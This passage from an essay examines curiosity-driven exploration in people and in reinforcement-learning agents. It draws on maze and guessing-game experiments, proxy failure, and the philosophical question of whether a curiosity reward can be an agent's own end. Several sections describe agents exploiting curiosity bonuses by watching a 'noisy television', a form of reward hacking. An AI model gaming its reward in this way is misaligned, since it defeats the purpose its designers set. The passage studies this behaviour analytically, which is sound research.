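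Poor learning is therefore not an obvious explanation. However, people drew their maps at the end, so the test doesn't measure how much they knew in the second round. Someone can also know the way to one goal without being sure that the random region doesn't contain another. With 50 pictures drawn at random, it takes about 225 draws on average to see them all, and the participants didn't know how many there were. Some of the 2-franc group's persistence may have been a reasonable attempt to check for another goal.

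### Novelty, surprise or information

To find out what attracted people to the region, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four artificial agents to the participants' choices. Each agent estimated how much money its actions would bring. Three also estimated a future curiosity reward, based on novelty in one agent, surprise in another and information gain in the third. The weights on money and curiosity could differ between the groups, so any of the three could reproduce the finding that hopeful people explored more.

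Surprise was the usual surprisal, so it depended on how likely the agent thought a picture was to follow the last click. Novelty depended only on how rare the picture had been:

novelty = −log p(picture)

Here p is the share of all the pictures seen so far that were this picture.

Suppose someone has taken 400 steps, half of them in the random region. Each of the 50 random pictures has come up about four times, or 1% of the total, which gives it a novelty of 6.6 bits. The eight pictures on the path and in the traps have come up about 25 times each, for a novelty of 4 bits, so novelty draws the person to the random region. Surprise does too, because a click that leads to one of 50 equally likely pictures gives 5.6 bits of surprise even to someone who knows the probabilities, while a click with a known result gives none.

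A surprise-seeker has no reason to leave the random region, but a novelty-seeker can have one. If it spends 95% of its steps there, it has a reason to go back to the path, because the neglected pictures on the path are worth about 7.3 bits each and the random ones about 5.7. Since 50 of the 58 pictures that aren't goals are in the random region, a novelty-seeker that ignored money would tend to spend about 86% of its time there. This kind of novelty never runs out, because it depends on a picture's share of all visits, whereas a bonus of 1/√N would slowly fade.

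Information gain fades as the agent learns where the disks lead, so an agent seeking information should lose interest in the region. But the maze has 101 disks with random results, one on the path and two below each random picture, so this takes a long time if the agent learns about each disk separately. This may be why information gain was the second-best explanation.

The researchers fitted each agent to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty-seeking agent best explained most people's choices, overall and within each group. It also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of their behaviour, although the agents that sought surprise or information roughly reproduced several of the same patterns. The novelty-seeking agent correctly predicted a person's next click more than 40% of the time in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33%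 for guessing.

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their agent, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a summary of the data and don't claim that it reproduces what went on in people's minds. The maze also combines randomness with variety, since the random region contains most of the pictures. A region that switched at random between only two pictures would be a clearer test, because a surprise-seeker would stay there while a novelty-seeker would soon tire of both pictures.

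An earlier study by the same group shows why seeking novelty can be a good habit. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) gave 12 people a maze of ten pictures with a goal and no random region. Participants reached the goal in 118 steps on average, while clicking at random would have taken about 10,000. Seeking novelty again explained their search better than seeking surprise or uncertainty. Mistakes kept sending people back to the traps, so the pictures they had seen least were the ones closest to the goal, and seeking novelty led them towards it. This does not hold in the random region of the later maze, where pictures stay rare without being close to the goal.

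People can also lose money by choosing novelty in a much simpler task. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (2025) describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which participants could choose between a familiar option that paid off half the time and a new one. Their experience suggested that such new options paid off only 20% of the time, yet they chose the new option in more than 40% of trials.

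### When people can see themselves learning

Other experiments suggest that people also notice whether they are learning. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Participants chose one of four families of monsters, saw a member of it, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned at once whether they were right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules that differed in difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After practising with each family, participants made 250 guesses and could switch families whenever they liked.

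The researchers then tried to explain each person's choices by how often the person had recently been right about a family and how much this success rate had changed over the last 15 guesses, which is a measure of learning progress. For more than 70% of participants, the two together explained the choices better than either did alone.

Some people mainly chose families they often got wrong, and others mainly chose ones they were getting better at. After about 80 guesses, those drawn to errors increasingly turned to the random family, much as an agent with a prediction-error bonus would. Only about 35% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of those drawn to progress. The researchers sorted people by the same choices that determined what they practised, so this comparison doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results. The average weight on progress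 was close to zero and varied widely between people, so the results also don't mean that most people seek progress.

Half of the participants were told only to play, and they spent 23% of their guesses on the random family, slightly less than the 25% an even split would give. The other half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and they spent 37% on the random family, more than on any other. This effort was wasted but understandable, since someone who doesn't know that a family is unlearnable has good reason to practise the one they do worst on.

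*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found that learning progress and novelty affect different decisions. Fifty-five students guessed where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They got no reward and could switch between three characters at any time. They tended to stay with a character while their guesses were improving, and novelty had no clear effect on when they left. When they chose the next character, novelty mattered more than expected progress, though its influence weakened during the game. One character reappeared in widely scattered places. The students' guesses about it never improved, and they liked it least.

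Poli and colleagues argue that novelty alone can't explain human exploration, because it would push people into situations where there is nothing to learn. People did spend time in such a situation in the 2025 maze, which weakens this argument. The finding that students stayed longer while they were improving is stronger evidence, because a preference for novelty doesn't explain it.

People will also try things they have little hope of mastering. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, let adults choose freely among short computer games in which they had to hit a key as dots crossed a line. Most players began with slow games and moved on to faster ones. When there were 64 speeds, a majority tried even the fastest games, where they caught only about a tenth of the dots. The researchers suggest that players wanted to know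 the limits of the games on offer. An agent rewarded only for progress would have little reason to try games that hard.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure learning progress. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes counting any change in performance, up or down, and calls for new experiments to distinguish the competing definitions. If a brain used this measure, forgetting something and relearning it would both be rewarding.

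### Infants and moderate surprise

Infants can't follow instructions or explain their choices, but researchers can record when they look away. For *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-olds animations in which, for example, a screen repeatedly rose to reveal a toy or an empty space. A statistical model calculated how surprising each event was, given what the infant had seen so far. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. In the experiment with the rising screen, they were least likely to look away when an event's surprisal was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. The effect was small in that experiment and larger in a second one, in which toys popped out of three boxes.

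A preference for moderate surprise fits Berlyne's old theory, and it would protect an infant from a television with a million possible pictures, because each picture carries about 20 bits. But it wouldn't protect against every kind of noise. A fair coin flip, or a pixel that turns black or white at random, carries 1 bit, close to the amount that best held the infants' attention. Avoiding extreme surprise is therefore different from noticing that there is nothing left to learn.

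Other studies come closer to measuring learning. Poli and colleagues report that in their earlier work, infants kept looking at a sequence while it was still informative and tended to look away when it offered nothing to learn. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (2023) used sequences in which the first few items always carried the most information, and concluded that infants learn to give less weight to the later ones. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) explains that such a skill matters because children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on something like the pattern of raindrops, which they can never learn to predict.

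### Why the experiments may disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the feedback people received. In the guessing games, participants learned after every guess whether they were right or how close they had come, so they could notice when they had stopped improving. In the maze, people made no predictions and received no such feedback, so a person clicking through random pictures had no success rate that could level off.

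The guessing games and the maze also used different kinds of noise. In the guessing games, the random monster family looked much like the others, and only the answers were unpredictable. The family soon stopped being novel, but people kept making errors. The maze's random region had 50 different pictures, each of which stayed rare. Similarly, a count-based agent gets stuck on a television with a million frames but not on one with ten. The maze was therefore better for detecting an appetite for novelty, and the guessing games were better for detecting an interest in errors and progress.

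People also had different reasons to explore. Modirshanechi and colleagues had people search a maze for money, and they warn that such a search may not work in the same way as exploration without a reward. People spent more time on noise when they had an outside reason to keep looking, such as the hope of a better prize in the maze or the prospect of a test in the monster game. Some of the attraction of noise therefore seems to come from hope or diligence instead of curiosity for its own sake.

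### Giant eggs and false sweetness

Other evolved drives besides curiosity can respond to the wrong thing. In the 1930s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that birds with small, pale blue, speckled eggs preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* recounts that male stickleback fish would also ignore a real rival to fight a dummy with a redder underside. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli. A response to colour and size usually leads a bird to its own eggs, because plaster eggs don't occur in nature. A television showing random static may be a supernormal stimulus for novelty, since it produces more new pictures per minute than any natural scene.

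John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe a general pattern they call proxy failure. A system with a goal can rarely measure it directly, so the system rewards or selects things according to a proxy. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for rat tails. Some residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and others bred rats for their tails. John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to drift away from its goal when it both has consequences and can be raised without serving the goal.

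In John and colleagues' account of addiction, the brain uses bursts of dopamine as a proxy for how valuable an action is. A drug raises the dopamine signal directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking it whether or not it does the person any good. This requires no intent to exploit the signal, just as an agent in front of a television isn't trying to cheat its designer.

The paper also lists exploration as an example, with knowledge as the goal and a reward signal for novelty as the proxy. On this account, in the maze, the plan "click the disk that leads to the random pictures" would keep bringing novelty, so the brain would strengthen it even though it soon stopped bringing useful knowledge. This fits the behaviour Modirshanechi and colleagues observed. But the paper is theoretical, and the maze experiment didn't measure brain signals, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

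Whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal counts. Sweetness helps animals find energy-rich food, and the sweetener aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. If the goal is energy, the taste for sweetness has failed. But many people buy aspartame because they want the taste without the calories. John and colleagues call this proxy appropriation, since people exploit a flaw in one of their own drives to serve another goal.

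The same question arises about social media, which Modirshanechi and colleagues compare to their random region. Someone who keeps scrolling may be neglecting something more important, or may just want to relax for ten minutes. This is only an analogy, since they didn't study social media and its videos aren't random noise.

### Hope, stopping and regret

Most participants in the maze had a reason to keep exploring, because the researchers had told them that better prizes existed and they hadn't yet found the best one. An agent with a prediction-error bonus can stay in front of a television without any prospect of a prize. The 4-franc group is the closest human parallel, since its members had no more money to gain, but they explored less than the others.

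People could also leave the random region through a disk that was in the same position below all 50 pictures, and they were free to quit the experiment at any time. An agent at a television can usually walk away too, but if the bonus is its only reward, it may have no greater reward to find elsewhere. The experiment also lasted only five rounds, so it shows that interest in the random region persisted over that time, but not that anyone would stay there indefinitely.

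Outside the laboratory, hunger, tiredness or the wish to see friends would soon interrupt a person who kept looking at random pictures. John and colleagues add that most people deliberately restrain impulses they consider harmful, and that laws and social customs help them do so. Designers can also give an agent several rewards, but an agent with only a curiosity reward has no other drive to interrupt it.

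A person may also look back on an hour of random pictures and regret it. Modirshanechi and colleagues report no data on regret, but the experience is familiar, and it depends on having a view about how best to spend one's time. John and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal by their behaviour from the goals they would endorse. Some economists deny that the two can conflict. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, for example, argued that an addict who takes drugs must by definition prefer to take them. An agent trained only on prediction error has no separate goals to endorse, so even if it leaves the television, it hasn't decided that it was wasting its time.

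## Does exploitability show that a curiosity reward is only a designed proxy?

Agents exploit curiosity rewards easily, which seems to support an older claim that machines have no stake in what they do. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in a 1979 essay that "computers don't give a damn", a line quoted in Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, his reason was that a computer has no sense of self, so nothing that happens to it can diminish that self, as shame or guilt can diminish a person's. Haugeland was concerned with language, and argued that translating a story about an embarrassing moment requires understanding what makes it embarrassing.

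Dreyfus (1992), another philosopher, raised a related worry about reinforcement learning in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He welcomed the fact that a machine that learns from feedback doesn't need a teacher who knows the right action. But a programmer still has to write the rule that assigns a reward to each step. In a game, that rule follows from the nature of the game. Dreyfus saw no such rule for ordinary human life, and thought people don't need one because they sense directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, how well they are doing. In a 2007 essay, he added that things could be significant to a machine in the way they are to us only if its program included a model of a body very much like ours, with our pleasures, pains and cultural background.

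A curiosity reward seems to partly answer Dreyfus, since Burda and colleagues used a prediction-error bonus in 54 environments without writing a new rule for each. But the bonus led to useful behaviour only where unpredictable things happened to be worth seeing, and people had to find out where that was. The noisy television therefore supports Dreyfus's point about the programmer's knowledge. It is less clear whether it also supports the claim about stakes.

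### The argument in four premises

Haugeland and Dreyfus argued from what machines lack. A sceptic could try to reach a similar conclusion from what curious agents do:

1. Curiosity rewards have degenerate optima.
2. If the optimum of a reward defeats a purpose, the reward is a proxy for that purpose.
3. The purpose is the designer's.
4. A proxy for someone else's purpose is not the agent's own end.

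It would follow that a curiosity reward is not the agent's own end, however persistently the agent pursues it.

Good evidence supports the first premise. An agent can exploit a bonus for prediction error by watching random pictures, a bonus for novelty by watching a screen with a million frames, and a bonus for compression progress by using Yudkowsky's encryption device. But a bonus that fails in one environment can be harmless in another, so the premise is defensible only if it means that each of these rewards has a degenerate optimum in some environments.

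The argument is also partly circular. Nobody can identify a degenerate optimum from the agent's behaviour and the reward formula alone. Calling the behaviour an exploit assumes that the reward is there to serve some purpose, which is a large part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

The second premise is false as it stands. A chess program rewarded for winning will beat a beginner in twenty moves, which defeats the purpose of giving the beginner an enjoyable game. That doesn't make winning a proxy for the beginner's enjoyment, unless somebody chose the reward for that purpose. A reward can also be a proxy without being exploitable. Lidayan and colleagues converted a prediction-error bonus into a form that can't permanently draw an agent away from its task, but the new bonus is as much the designers' instrument as the old one. A reward is a proxy because someone chose it to serve another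 goal, and an exploit shows only that it serves that goal imperfectly.

An exploit such as staying in front of a television is good evidence that the agent was pursuing prediction error all along rather than learning, whatever its designer hoped. This counts against describing it as an agent that wants to understand its world, but not against saying that it pursues error for its own sake.

The premise that the purpose is the designer's holds for nearly every curiosity reward researchers have built. Lidayan's team describe reward hacking as harming "the underlying rewards we care about", where "we" are the people who build the agents. Even when a search or training produces the reward, people set the score that guides the process. If an agent also has a task reward and loses points because it watches television, it does worse by a standard built into its own learning as well as by the designer's.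 An agent with only a curiosity reward has no such second standard.

### A child who plays too much chess

The remaining premise is that a proxy for someone else's purpose can't be the agent's own end, and an ordinary example counts against it. Suppose that parents give their daughter a chess set because they hope it will improve her marks at school. It does at first, but then she comes to love the game, plays until midnight, and her marks fall. Her parents used chess as a proxy for schoolwork, and by their standard she has found its degenerate optimum. Yet few people would conclude that her love of chess isn't her own. If anything, the fact that she keeps playing against her parents' wishes makes it easier to believe that it is.

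The sceptic can answer that the parents only offered her a game, whereas a designer writes the reward itself. But suppose the parents had edited her genes before birth to make her unusually curious, because they wanted a scientist in the family. That would be objectionable, but the curiosity that led her to take radios apart would still be her own. So the fact that a designer gave an agent an end can't be enough to show that the end isn't the agent's own. To defend the premise, the sceptic has to explain what makes an end an agent's own.

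Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers one for a very basic kind of agent. Butlin starts from the idea that a history of selection or learning can set standards of success. The heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for doing so, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. But a heart has no goals. On Butlin's account, a whole system has goals only if its learning used information about how its outputs change what it encounters next, and worked to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

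Butlin contrasts two programs, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures. The training procedure supplied the correct label each time, and AlexNet's answer for one picture did not affect which picture came next. AlexNet has the function of classifying images but no goal. DQN learned to play Atari games from the score. It sometimes had to make a move that scored nothing to reach a place where it could score, and its learning procedure gave the earlier move credit for the later points. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and considers it the mark of an agent.

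A curious agent can meet this condition on its way to the television. Suppose the television is at the end of an empty corridor ten steps long. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever is worth 25, so the start of the corridor is worth 25 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 22.6. As the agent learns, this value spreads back from the television one step at a time, until the agent walks down a corridor that gives no reward because the television is at the other end. By Butlin's criteria, the agent has the goal of collecting more curiosity reward, regardless of who wrote the reward formula.

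The distinction between functions and goals also shows where the sceptic's argument goes wrong. The designer gave the bonus the function of making the agent explore, and through learning the agent acquired the goal of collecting the bonus. In front of the television, the agent achieves that goal even though the bonus no longer makes it explore. A curiosity reward can therefore be a designed proxy without being only that, because collecting it is also the agent's goal.

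According to Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on its history as well as its behaviour. A copy that learned by imitation to reproduce every move the curious agent makes would walk down the same corridor and stand in front of the same television. Butlin would deny that the copy is an agent, because its training never used information about where its moves led. Watching television is therefore not enough to show that a system has a goal.

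A sceptic could accept this account and reply that such goals are too thin to matter, since Butlin doesn't claim that it describes what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. *Desire homuncularism* makes this argument about AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. AlphaGo has a complex model of the game, but its goal is as thin as a thermostat's, which is why people hesitate to say that it truly cares about winning. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions, one of which is autonomy. A highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer didn't supply, as cats acquire new preferences during their lives. An agent with a fixed curiosity bonus finds new ways to earn it, but the bonus itself stays the same.

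These doubts about whether the end is the agent's own in any rich sense are serious, but they don't depend on exploits. AlphaGo's reward for winning was exactly what its designers wanted, and it led to no behaviour comparable to watching static, yet *Desire homuncularism* still questions whether AlphaGo cares. If the same doubt can arise about a reward that works as intended, a curious agent's attraction to the television can't be what justifies it.

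### When human curiosity is exploitable too

The origin of human curiosity presumably resembles design in one respect. Barto and colleagues suggest that evolution made exploring rewarding because cautious exploration helps an animal find food efficiently and escape when it has to. A liking for new things stands in for those benefits but can fail to bring them. In the maze used by Modirshanechi and colleagues, some people kept going back to random pictures after they had found the most valuable prize. The parity objection is that if an exploit showed that a drive wasn't really one's own, people's curiosity wouldn't be their own either.

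Some invented odds show how much it weakens the argument. Suppose that 95% of designed proxies are exploitable, and that 90% of the drives agents have as their own are exploitable as well. Someone who thinks a reward is equally likely to be one or the other then discovers an exploit. The probability that it is merely a designed proxy becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Finding an exploit raises the probability that the reward is only a designed proxy from 50% to about 51%. This calculation treats a designed proxy and genuine intrinsic motivation as mutually exclusive, as the sceptic does. A reward that nobody could exploit would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 33%, or 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10). But confirming that no exploit exists would require searching every environment the agent might ever meet.

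The result depends mostly on the share of agents' own drives that are exploitable. If that share were only 10%, finding one exploit would raise the probability that a curiosity reward is a mere proxy to about 90%, and the sceptic would have a strong argument. Nobody has measured the share, but drugs, sweeteners and Tinbergen's plaster eggs suggest that exploitable drives are common in animals.

The sceptic can point out that evolution has no purposes, so human curiosity isn't a proxy for anyone's purpose, whereas the bonus an agent gets for watching television is a proxy for its designer's. This difference is real, but it is about where the reward came from, which anyone can establish without putting the agent in front of a television.

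It is also unclear why the difference should matter to the agent. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats the two origins alike. In any reinforcement learner, a designer or biology has to fix the reward function before learning can begin, and that function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. If Sripada is right, a reinforcement learner comes to have ends by having its basic ends fixed in advance. The troubling consequence Sripada sees is about responsibility. An agent whose reward function favours bad outcomes can't correct this by learning, so it seems wrong to blame the agent for what it does. The same would hold for people if they turned out to be reinforcement learners, which Sripada considers an open empirical question.

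### Stronger versions of the argument

The sceptic can make a better case by pointing out that the agents didn't detect their own failure. Researchers had to discover that the agents were stuck at televisions and then repair the rewards. Dreyfus made this complaint about networks that learn from labelled examples. They can't recognise when what they have learned is inappropriate, so a person has to do it for them. He expected reinforcement learning to do better, because a change in the world would change the reward and the agent would adapt.

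The television is a case in which that doesn't happen. Many agents learn from a quantity called the temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse things are going than the agent expected:

error = reward + γ × value of the best next action − value of the action just taken

An agent that has learned to watch the one-pixel television values watching at 25. Each further step gives a temporal-difference error of 0.25 + 0.99 × 25 − 25 = 0, which means that watching is going as expected. If someone unplugged the set and the world model learned to predict the blank screen, the bonus would fall to zero and the error would be −0.25. In this agent's learning, the end of the noise is therefore worse than expected, but the noise itself never is. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in a simple form of training, the network processes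 an observation and produces an action but doesn't process the reward, which only determines how its connections change afterwards.

The best reply is that there is no failure for the agent to notice, because it is succeeding by the standard of its own reward and failing only by the designer's. People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Sex evolved to be rewarding because it leads to reproduction. A couple who use contraception prevent that outcome, but they don't experience this as a malfunction, and nobody infers that the desire belongs to evolution and not to them. A more telling weakness would be an agent's inability to notice when it was failing by its own standards.

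The sceptic can also argue from similarity, because whether static counts as novel depends largely on how the designer has made the agent compare pictures. Dreyfus tells a story, probably a legend, about an army network that was trained to pick out photographs of forests with tanks hidden in them. It learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on different days. Dreyfus asks whether such a network has failed to generalise or has used a different definition of "the same type". To get the definition they want, researchers have to restrict in advance which generalisations the network can make. An agent built on a network restricted in this way would earn novelty rewards only for differences that somebody else considered worth noticing.

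But dependence on inherited categories can't be what separates machines from people, because people didn't choose their sense of similarity either. Dreyfus himself says that we see symmetrical objects as similar because of our bodies. And in random network distillation, the measure of similarity comes partly from random settings that nobody picked.

The objection does point to a way that people differ from most curious agents, which is that people's goals can change what counts as new to them. A birdwatcher who wants to find a rare warbler learns to see differences between birds that used to look the same to her. The encoder in Pathak's curiosity module also learns which differences to keep, but it learns from a task its designers set, and nothing makes it keep a difference because the agent has a use for it.

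Mittal and Gupta could limit the reward an agent collects without making progress, but only by scoring the agent on examples it could neither choose nor change. The sceptic may finally argue that an interest isn't the agent's own if someone else has to keep the agent from exploiting the reward.

If needing a safeguard against exploitation showed that a machine's curiosity was only a designed proxy, the same reasoning would apply to human curiosity. Medical researchers often test a drug without knowing which patients received it, because they might otherwise see the result they hope for, but this precaution doesn't make their curiosity someone else's. A guarantee against exploitation also has to define exploitation. If exploitation means defeating the designer's purpose, that definition already explains why the test must come from the designer.

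### Errors that an agent can detect for itself

These replies all suggest looking for cases where the agent fails by its own standards. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, built a theory of representation around this idea. He argues that a representation can be wrong for the system that has it only if the system can detect the error itself, which it can do by acting on an expectation and finding that things turn out otherwise. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees can't detect its error, so it is wrong only for the person who reads it. Bickhard connects errors that a system can detect to how living things maintain themselves, because an organism that acts on a false expectation may come to harm.

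The agent at the television detects errors in its forecasts of the picture, and it gets more reward for larger errors. But to detect that watching itself is a mistake, the agent would have to expect watching to bring something, such as better forecasts, and discover that it doesn't.

An agent using Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou's team, comes closer, because it can be wrong about whether it is making progress and can detect that it isn't learning. But it has no other goal that watching hours of film could hinder. It therefore can't be wrong about whether its progress is worth making, or detect that what it is learning is useless, as the long film was to the caterpillar.

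To distinguish the two hypotheses, a test needs a result that is common among agents with ends of their own and rare among agents that only follow a designer's proxy. Suppose, again with invented odds, that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second would show some pattern of behaviour. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, seeing that pattern would raise the probability that the agent has its own end from 50% to about 86% (0.6/0.7), a much larger shift than any exploit could produce in the earlier example.

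One such pattern might be leaving a kind of trap that nobody foresaw. If an agent leaves a television showing static after its designers have added a correction for noise, this shows that the designers understood noise. It would be more impressive if an agent without such a correction began to avoid static because watching it had kept the agent from something else it was pursuing. It would be better still if the agent then gave less weight to surprise in other places where surprise had led to nothing useful.

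It wouldn't be enough for an agent to change its own reward, since Metoyer's agents did badly once they could switch off their needs. The change would also have to serve another of the agent's ends. Sripada sees a regress here. If an agent uses a higher-order reward to select its reward function, something must already have fixed the higher-order reward. The regress is a problem for anyone who requires an agent to choose all its ends, but that requirement would also rule out human ends if people are reinforcement learners. A more reasonable requirement is that an agent can correct some of its ends in light of others.

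### Three agents at the television

Three hypothetical robots come across the one-pixel television. The first, the watcher, receives only the prediction-error bonus of 0.25 per step, and it keeps watching.

The second robot has a boredom term. It receives the same bonus, minus a penalty that starts at 0.01 and grows by 0.01 with each consecutive step in the room. After 25 steps the penalty equals the bonus, so the robot has no reason to stay longer, which an onlooker might mistake for a loss of interest in noise. If the penalty starts again from 0.01 whenever the robot comes back, and the corridor outside gives no reward, its best policy is to watch for six steps, step into the corridor and return at once. Repeating this yields about 0.18 per step indefinitely, so the designer has replaced one degenerate optimum with another.

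The third robot is a courier. It also receives the bonus, but it earns 8 for each parcel it delivers, and a delivery takes 20 steps. It plans ahead using a model of its surroundings. Twenty steps in front of the television would earn it 5, less than a delivery would. The courier therefore leaves because watching would take time away from its deliveries.

If the only observation is that a robot walked away, the timed robot and the courier look the same. Changing the circumstances separates them:

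| Situation | Watcher | Robot with a boredom term | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel, parcels waiting | Stays | Leaves when the penalty builds up | Leaves at once |
| Random pixel, no parcels | Stays | Leaves when the penalty builds up | Stays |
| Street map, parcels waiting | Leaves once it can predict the picture | Leaves when the penalty builds up, or sooner | Studies the map if that will speed up deliveries |

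Only the street map requires a courier that can plan for what it might learn, like the ideal explorer of Lidayan's team. An ordinary planner is enough for the other two rows. When there are no parcels, the courier watches static just as the watcher does, and by its own standards it loses nothing. Whether it stays or leaves depends on what else it has to do, so its staying is as informative as its leaving. The robot with the boredom term leaves whether or not there are parcels, for a reason unrelated to anything else it pursues.

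On Butlin's 2022 account, all three have goals if they have learned to act for the sake of later reward. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons. The courier would qualify. Dung suggests that the kind of agency philosophers usually have in mind may also require an agent to represent its reasons as reasons and be able to approve or reject them. The courier would not meet that requirement, because it can calculate that deliveries bring more reward but can't evaluate whether deliveries should matter.

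The courier can also make an error that it could detect for itself. If its model underestimates how long it spends at the screen, it will deliver fewer parcels than it predicted, which gives it grounds to correct the model and leave earlier next time. The watcher can't have such a shortfall, because it expects only more bonus from the television and gets it.

A sceptic will reply that the designer also chose the reward for parcels, so the courier's preference for deliveries is only a comparison between two formulas. If the designer doubled the weight on curiosity, 20 steps of static would yield a reward of 10 and the courier would put off delivering the parcels. It would have no basis for regretting the change. Sripada makes the same point with an agent rewarded for cheese. It might end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't knowingly and competently choose grapes over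 cheese.

This is a fair description of the courier, but it doesn't restore the original argument. The courier leaves the television, so the sceptic can no longer point to an exploit and has to rely on the designer's control over the weights. Illness or a drug can also shift people's weights in ways they don't control. But a person's other concerns usually stay the same and work against the shift, and sometimes a considered view about how to live does too. The courier has only two concerns and no such view.

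Haugeland's complaint also still applies, because a late parcel does the courier no harm. If its deliveries paid for its electricity, the courier would come closer to the self-maintenance that Hamidi and Deacon consider necessary for agency. Butlin gives a reason to doubt a related claim, that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that pleasant and unpleasant experiences require. Animals also have such experiences in connection with reproduction, which doesn't keep the individual animal alive, and a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind them. If this is right, losses could matter to the courier even if they never threatened its power supply, but only if it had conscious experiences. Leaving a television is no evidence that it has them.
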